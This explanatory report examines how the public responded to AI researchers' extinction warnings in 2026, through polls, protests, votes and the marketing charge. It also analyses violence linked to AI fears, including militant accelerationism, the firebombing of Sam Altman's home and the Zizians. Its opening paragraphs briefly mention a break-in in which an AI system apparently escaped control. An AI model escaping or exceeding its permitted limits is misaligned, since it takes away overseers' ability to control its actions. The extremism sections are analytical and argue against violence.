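The Hugging Face break-in helped cause the warnings. Amodei names it as one of the two things that convinced him, and without it he might not have written the essay that Altman and Musk endorsed. Journalists then mentioned the break-in to explain what the researchers feared, so people who answered polls in late September had probably heard about the break-in and the warnings in the same news report.

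The timing of the polls only slightly helps separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, so the August Reuters/Ipsos poll already included any effect of the first reports, which gives some reason to credit the change by September to the warnings. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in, and many Americans may have learned about it in September because the warnings brought it back into the news.

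Hearing about both the warning and the break-in may also have had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. Suppose 40 percent of people are worried about AI if they hear about neither, 42 percent if they hear only the warning, 44 percent if they hear only about the break-in, and 52 percent if they hear about both. The warning alone accounts for 2 points of the 12-point rise and the break-in alone for 4. The other 6 points appear only when people hear about both, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the total rise the warning caused. An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could measure all of these numbers, but in September few people could have heard one story without the other.

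There is some evidence that the real effects combined in this way. The focus groups that Engagious told about the break-in took the danger more seriously than its earlier groups had. A researcher's warning that AI could escape control is easier to believe when an AI system has recently done so.

### What people said they did

The most direct evidence of changed behaviour comes from Britain, where the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four adults had stopped using AI, or were using it less, because of the warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* adds that the great majority of them had cut down rather than stopped, and that around a third of people aged 18 to 34 had done one or the other.

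This may overstate the change. People are poor at remembering how often they use a chatbot, and a question that mentions the warnings encourages them to cite the warnings as their reason. Someone who used AI less in September because of a holiday might still say yes. The companies' usage records would be a better check, but even a real drop could be hard to see in total use. If 24 percent of users cut their use by a quarter and nobody else changed, total use would fall by 6 percent, which a growing industry could make up with new customers.

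Using AI less is also a slightly odd response to a risk of extinction, because one person who writes their own emails has no measurable effect on whether a company trains a dangerous system. Like wearing sunscreen, it is the kind of private precaution that fits Witte's model, and it may appeal to people because they can do it on their own. Some of them may have cut back simply because they no longer liked the product.

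Opinium also found that 69 percent of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 percent wanted less. Thirty-seven percent wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18 percent wanted development to stop altogether.

### Protests and the Pro-Human Assembly

Few people protested in the streets. Activists from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, repeated the Anthropic researchers' warnings outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September. PauseAI's London march, which drew about 300 people, had taken place in February, before the warnings.

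One activist went to jail more than three weeks before the September warnings, so her sentence was not a response to them. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley, California, began a seven-day sentence on 14 August. She and other members of StopAI had chained the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave. She is thought to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, and she said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm". A blockade with that aim can succeed by drawing attention, even if it doesn't stop any work at OpenAI.

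The Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington on 15 September. Its main speakers were Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump. Common Dreams reported that researchers, people from the industry and legislators argued there for a much tougher response to AI. Sanders complained that the public had been given almost no say in the technology. This unusual alliance shows that opposition to AI companies can cross party lines, but it's weaker evidence about voters, because organisers can pick the few politicians who agree. Sanders had also announced his bill before the September warnings.

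### Whether people believe the warning and do nothing

SmarterArticles makes this claim most plainly, arguing that if more than half of Americans really expected AI to bring destruction, there would be enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters, but instead "Nothing happened." It describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to summarise a document.

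Some of the evidence for this is weak. The march of 300 people took place six months before the September warnings. The essay also cites AI's absence from a March Gallup survey of national worries, but AI was not among the 16 problems Gallup asked people to rate. The essay came out on 12 October, about a month after the warnings, which is very little time to build an organisation or pass a law.

Continuing to use a chatbot doesn't show that someone's fear of AI is insincere. A person can want a law against dangerous AI and still use safe AI, just as people who want less air traffic sometimes fly.

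The Argument's June poll, reported by Jain, is much better evidence. Voters could name two top issues, and only 6 percent named AI. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it, while about 2 percent expected extinction and did name it. AI was therefore a top issue for around 7 percent of those who expected extinction and around 5 percent of those who didn't. Rounding makes these shares uncertain, but the difference is small. Before September, at least, thinking that AI would probably end humanity hardly affected whether a voter made it a priority, and most of those who made it a priority must have had other reasons.

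The poll's headline, which says these voters "don't care", overstates the result. Someone who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, cares about it but isn't counted in the 6 percent. Others may have said that extinction was likely after only a few seconds' thought, and they wouldn't necessarily act on that answer.

Another problem with the claim is that people did not all have the same opportunities to act. Coxon gave up a job, more than a thousand employees signed a letter that their employers might not have liked, legislators wrote a bill, and six companies made promises at the White House. Most of the public had no comparable way to respond, apart from joining a small campaign or writing to a representative, and the surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that few would expect a citizen's efforts to achieve much. A more defensible version of the claim is that many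 Americans say AI may destroy humanity, large majorities support rules for it, and very few do anything demanding about it. The same was true of nuclear war in the 1980s, and is true of most political causes.

### Whether AI affected the vote on 3 November

The midterm elections came eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. The super PACs' results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, and so is the Democrats' success, since voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms.

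AI can change a vote only if the voter thinks it is important, the candidates disagree about it, and the voter was planning to choose the candidate whose AI policy they liked less. Suppose the warnings raised the share of voters who ranked AI in their top two issues from 6 to 18 percent. If, in every 100 voters, 12 of those 18 already supported the candidate whose AI policy they preferred, and one of the other six switched to that candidate, the candidate would gain one vote and the opponent would lose one. The margin would move by 2 points, which would be enough to decide a close race but hard to notice in a national result.

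The real effect of the extinction warnings may well have been smaller. YouGov's figures suggest that concern grew mostly among liberals, most of whom were going to vote for Democrats anyway. Trump's voters were split, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent for continued development. Nearly half of them thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

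Data centres were more likely than the extinction warnings to change votes. They affect electricity bills and water supplies in particular districts, and a candidate can promise to block one. In an Associated Press poll published on 16 September, about 60 percent of people supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties. The Straits Times reports that construction noise had angered neighbours and put pressure on politicians before the election. A Democrat who won votes by opposing a data centre would have benefited from discontent with AI, but those votes should not be counted as a response to the extinction warnings. An exit poll would have to ask about data centres and extinction separately to distinguish the two concerns.

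### The charge that extinction talk is marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products, because a machine that might kill everyone seems powerful and therefore valuable. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the September statements might reflect public relations or marketing pressures as companies prepared for possible stock market debuts. In the French part of the Politico poll, 25 percent of respondents, and 34 percent of those aged 25 to 34, thought employees who warn of extinction were trying to advertise how powerful their products are.

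The French AI company Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using the recent safety incidents to promote regulations that would stifle competition, though as a competitor it has its own interest in the matter. Andreessen and Sacks had earlier made the same charge of regulatory capture. It doesn't fit perfectly with the charge of marketing, because a company that wants strict rules has to persuade legislators that its product is dangerous, which may put off the customers it is supposed to be impressing.

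The sceptics can find some support in Amodei's essay. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and warns that a group of AI agents could take over the internet. An investor might find both claims exciting. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed down equally, the leaders would keep their lead. The only step Anthropic took alone was to let evaluators in, which is probably a much smaller sacrifice than slowing its research would be.

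As advertising to the public, though, the warnings seem to have failed. If Opinium's respondents are right about their own behaviour, nearly a quarter of British adults now use AI less because of them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Hall was talking about investors, who are a different audience. But an investor who takes the warnings seriously also has to consider that a government might halt the company's main business, so it isn't obvious whether extinction talk should make the shares worth more or less.

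Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote in his resignation posts that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six months to own any of their shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also claimed that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the companies are understating what their leaders believe, but nobody outside those conversations can check his claim.

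His case answers the suspicion of self-interest only for himself. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and a sceptic could say that he stood to benefit. Yet he told the public that his employer had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which was unlikely to attract customers. The worry also predates the companies, since I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge wrote about machines escaping human control decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

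Executives can believe a warning and also profit from it. A flood insurer gains when people worry about floods, but the risk of flooding may still be real. In France and the United States, about half of the people polled in each country thought the insiders who warned of extinction sincerely believed the warnings.

The companies' behaviour is a better test of their motives than their statements, since a company that only wanted publicity would avoid limits that cost it money. On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and it presumably lost some sales as a result. Altman said the company wanted to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". He may have feared the technology itself, or he may have worried that frightened customers would leave.

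## Violence by people who want collapse or fear extinction

Most people who feared AI in 2026 did little about it beyond answering polls or using chatbots less. A very small number of people have attacked or killed others because of a story about the end of the present order. Some want society to collapse and hope violence will cause it, while others fear a catastrophe and think violence can prevent it.

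### Militant accelerationism

Militant accelerationism is the far-right doctrine of using violence to bring about social collapse. The idea is several decades older than the name. In the 1970s Joseph Tommasi, an American neo-Nazi, gave up on winning over the public and founded a small group openly committed to terrorism. James Mason, who led the group after Tommasi's murder, promoted the same approach in a newsletter called *Siege*, which became a book in the 1990s. The book gained a wide neo-Nazi readership only in the 2010s, through the web forum Iron March and the Atomwaffen Division, a violent group.

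Neo-Nazis began to call this approach accelerationism in the late 2010s. Several analysts think the neo-Nazis got the word indirectly from Nick Land, whose anti-democratic essays had readers in online circles that overlapped with the far right. They took little else from him. Land expects capital to displace humanity without anyone's help, whereas the militants think that people must kill to bring about collapse and that one race should survive it.

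Militant accelerationists think society is too corrupt for them to seize the state and remake the nation, as earlier fascists hoped to do. They want attacks to provoke reprisals, and reprisals to force more people to take sides, until the state can no longer keep order and the survivors can found a racially pure society. Mattias Gardell, a scholar of the far right, points out that they expect most white people to die too, and think those people will deserve it. Norman Cohn found the same plot in medieval revolts.

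In March 2019 a gunman who endorsed the doctrine murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and several later attackers imitated him. The murders did not set off the wider conflict the gunman wanted. Within a month, New Zealand's parliament had banned most semi-automatic weapons, with one vote against. Even some neo-Nazis consider the strategy ineffective. The doctrine also doesn't explain why the militants, who are few and widely hated, would be the ones to build a new state if the strategy did destroy the old one.

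Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three Americans and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He both feared what technology would do to humanity and wanted industrial society to collapse before that happened. Abrams describes him as an inspiration to many anti-technology extremists.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. The FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to Villalobos, he was carrying a document that claimed responsibility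 for an attempt on Altman's life, named other AI executives and investors, and discussed human extinction.

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm (a legal category that includes firebombs), which carries up to 10. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to all of them on 5 May.

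His lawyers say he was in an acute mental health crisis, and in April they called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He had no criminal record. At a bail hearing in May, his lawyers said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor answered that the defendant had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

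ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July, the defendant's lawyer attributed the attack to acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No report of its outcome or of a verdict seems to have appeared since, and the law presumes him innocent.

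It isn't certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call could easily have an innocent explanation.

### What is known about the motive

Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary", though he later withdrew the word. Evidence that emerged over the next few days suggested a different motive. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama published six long posts online between January and March, including one about human extinction. He had also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and talked with them about killing technology executives.

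Extinction fears and psychosis can both be part of the explanation, because a severe illness can change how someone acts on a belief that millions of healthy people share. The dates fit this reading but don't prove it. He joined an online forum about the dangers of AI about two years before the attack, so his interest probably predates the crisis his lawyers describe. But illnesses of this kind often develop slowly, and only a full medical report could show when his began.

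The forum belonged to the campaign group PauseAI, whose *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and describes the man's involvement with the group. According to the statement, he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. A separate group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he learned that it would. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups said he had never been a member.

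PauseAI also argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because without them frightened people will act alone, with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an obvious interest in people believing it, and Moreno-Gama's case gives it mixed support. He had access to a peaceful movement for two years, and it didn't stop him. But he never took part in its campaigns, and nobody can count how many people such groups have talked out of violence.

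People angry about AI can also turn violent without fearing extinction. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that three days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centres, after one was approved in his district. Counting both attacks as "anti-AI violence" hides the difference between someone who expects human extinction and someone who may only object to a local data centre.

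### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, loosely organised group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came out of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and the dangers of AI. Abrams links the group to six deaths. Two were associates of the group, killed in violent confrontations. The others were a landlord in California, the parents of another associate in Pennsylvania, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont.

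LaSota wrote about the danger of AI, and fear of it helped bring several of the group together in the first place. Abrams says that LaSota embraced violence as a way to stop AI. No court is known to have found that this was the motive for any of the deaths, and none of the six victims was building AI, which counts against that motive. The landlord had been in a long dispute with members over rent, and the agent died after a traffic stop. The group also held militant views on animal rights and unusual theories about the mind. Even if members did not kill to prevent extinction, their beliefs about AI may have helped to cut them off from other people.

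### How many people want to tear society down

Militant accelerationists are few, but some surveys suggest that many more people like the idea of destruction. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measure a "need for chaos" with eight statements. One is that society should be burned to the ground. Another describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again, which is close to the militants' story. The researchers think this attitude develops in people who crave status and feel that society has shut them out, because disorder might give them a chance to rise.

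An early version of the research, from 2018, used surveys of 5,157 Americans and 1,336 Danes. About 24 percent of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40 percent agreed that they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. The version published in 2023 covered eight studies of Americans. High scorers were more willing to share hostile political rumours, whichever party the rumours attacked, though sharing a rumour is far from committing violence.

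The share of people who actually want destruction is probably much smaller than 24 or 40 percent. When Arceneaux and colleagues surveyed Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States for a 2021 article, they found that some people who seemed to want chaos mainly wanted to rebuild society, while others enjoyed destruction for its own sake. A voter who is fed up with Congress might agree that institutions should burn but mean only that they need replacing.

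Careless and joking answers also inflate figures like these. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in online panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. Sean Westwood and three colleagues found the same problem in research on support for political violence. Earlier estimates of the share of Americans who support it had a median of 18.5 percent. When Westwood and his colleagues asked more specific questions and accounted for inattentive respondents, their median was 2.9 percent.

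Fear of extinction from AI differs from the need for chaos, because people who fear extinction want humanity to survive. Someone could hold both attitudes, but the surveys of chaos-seekers are no evidence that people worried about AI are unusually likely to want society destroyed.

### Why concern about AI predicts so little

Suppose 38 percent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, or about 99 million people, are very concerned about AI. Suppose also that ten of them have attacked someone because of it, which is probably an overestimate, and that nobody else has. Even though every attacker would be very concerned about AI, only about one in 10 million very concerned people would be an attacker. Police could therefore infer almost nothing about whether a man was dangerous from knowing that he was very concerned.

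A good psychological test wouldn't solve the problem. If it picked out nine of the ten attackers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else in the group, it would flag nearly a million harmless people. Only about one in 110,000 of those flagged would be an attacker.

This doesn't prove that warnings about AI are harmless. If they raised the share of very concerned adults from 38 to 48 percent, another 26 million people would be very concerned. At the same rate, two or three of them would become attackers, and one attacker can kill many people. That estimate may be too high, because the newly worried may be calmer than those who were worried before, and some violent people would have found another cause. A belief can slightly affect how many attacks a country suffers even if it is useless for predicting what one person will do.

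Research on radicalisation suggests that other factors separate the few who attack from the many who share their views. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as separate problems, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people who act have no strong opinions beforehand. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues think violence usually takes three things: a need to feel significant, often after a humiliation or loss; a story that justifies violence; and a network of people who approve of it. A catastrophe story can supply only the second. In a 2021 review, Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues found that factors also linked to ordinary crime, such as low self-control, thrill-seeking and violent or criminal friends, tended to matter more than age, education or income.

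Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone terrorists with a similar number who belonged to groups, and found a history of mental illness in nearly a third of the lone terrorists and fewer than one in 20 of the group members. Most lone attackers had no known mental illness, and very few people with mental illnesses ever attack anyone. Gill and other colleagues found that friends or relatives had heard about the attacker's intentions beforehand in almost two-thirds of lone attacks. Talk of committing violence is therefore a far better reason to intervene than talk of human extinction.

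### Whether apocalyptic rhetoric raises the risk

Abrams argued in July 2026 that apocalyptic talk about AI may be making political violence worse. In this view, people who expect the world to end accept more risk and are more willing to take extreme action, because ordinary moral rules seem not to apply in the last days. Abrams cites the Islamic State and white supremacists as movements that use such stories to this effect. Abrams also blames industry leaders such as Altman and Elon Musk for much of the alarm about AI, and wants companies to stay open about risks but discuss them soberly.

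Others drew the same connection within days of the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on AI safety, objected to treating all critics as doomers who shouldn't voice their concerns, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

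Abrams's argument has some support from the American survey of end-of-world beliefs, in which people who expected the end soon said they were more willing to back extreme measures. But the survey didn't measure whether they acted on this. The comparison with the Islamic State and white supremacists is also loose, because followers of those movements look forward to what comes after the destruction and their leaders tell them to kill, while PauseAI tells its supporters not to.

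In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight" for something, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Forecasts of extinction from AI can be frightening without using violent language, and researchers don't seem to have tested whether they have the same effect. An experiment could measure only their effect on attitudes, because attacks are far too rare to study this way.

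The main reply to Abrams is that people who sincerely believe in a danger can't keep quiet about it because a few listeners may respond with violence. If the danger is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than any attacker would cause, and if it isn't, the right objection is that the warning is false. We don't expect doctors to hide a drug's lethal side effects in case a patient attacks the manufacturer. This reply doesn't defend every way of giving the warning. A scientist can say that AI may kill everyone without calling a particular executive a murderer, just as Marc Andreessen could argue for speed without talking of murder.

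Even someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone must also believe that peaceful politics can't prevent the disaster and that an attack can before violence seems justified. The second belief is hard to defend, even leaving morality aside. Several companies in more than one country are building similar systems, so killing one executive wouldn't stop the research, and it would give governments a reason to treat peaceful critics as a threat. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worried after the attack that such violence would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a radical fringe can instead give moderates more credibility, but a movement that gains influence this way still has to persuade a government to act.

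Campaigners who warn of extinction can be careful about how they describe force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that governments destroy data centres that defy a treaty, but a careless summary could make this sound like permission for anyone with a grievance. Telling people that extinction is certain and that politics has already failed is riskier still, because a desperate listener who believes it will see no peaceful options left and may consider violence.
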